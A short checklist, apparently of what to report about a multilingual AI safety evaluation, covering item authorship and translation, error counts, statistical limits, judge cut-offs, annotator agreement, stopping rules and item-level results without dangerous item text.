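- who wrote, translated and checked the items
- the number of errors and, for parallel items, the two-by-two table against English
- the one-sided limit or interval, the number of languages and models tested, and any correction
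- the cut-off, with the share of harmful and of good answers that pass it in each language
- the agreement between annotators, and between the judge and the annotators, in each language
- the stopping rule and the number of times anyone looked at the results
- the item-level results, without the text of dangerous items
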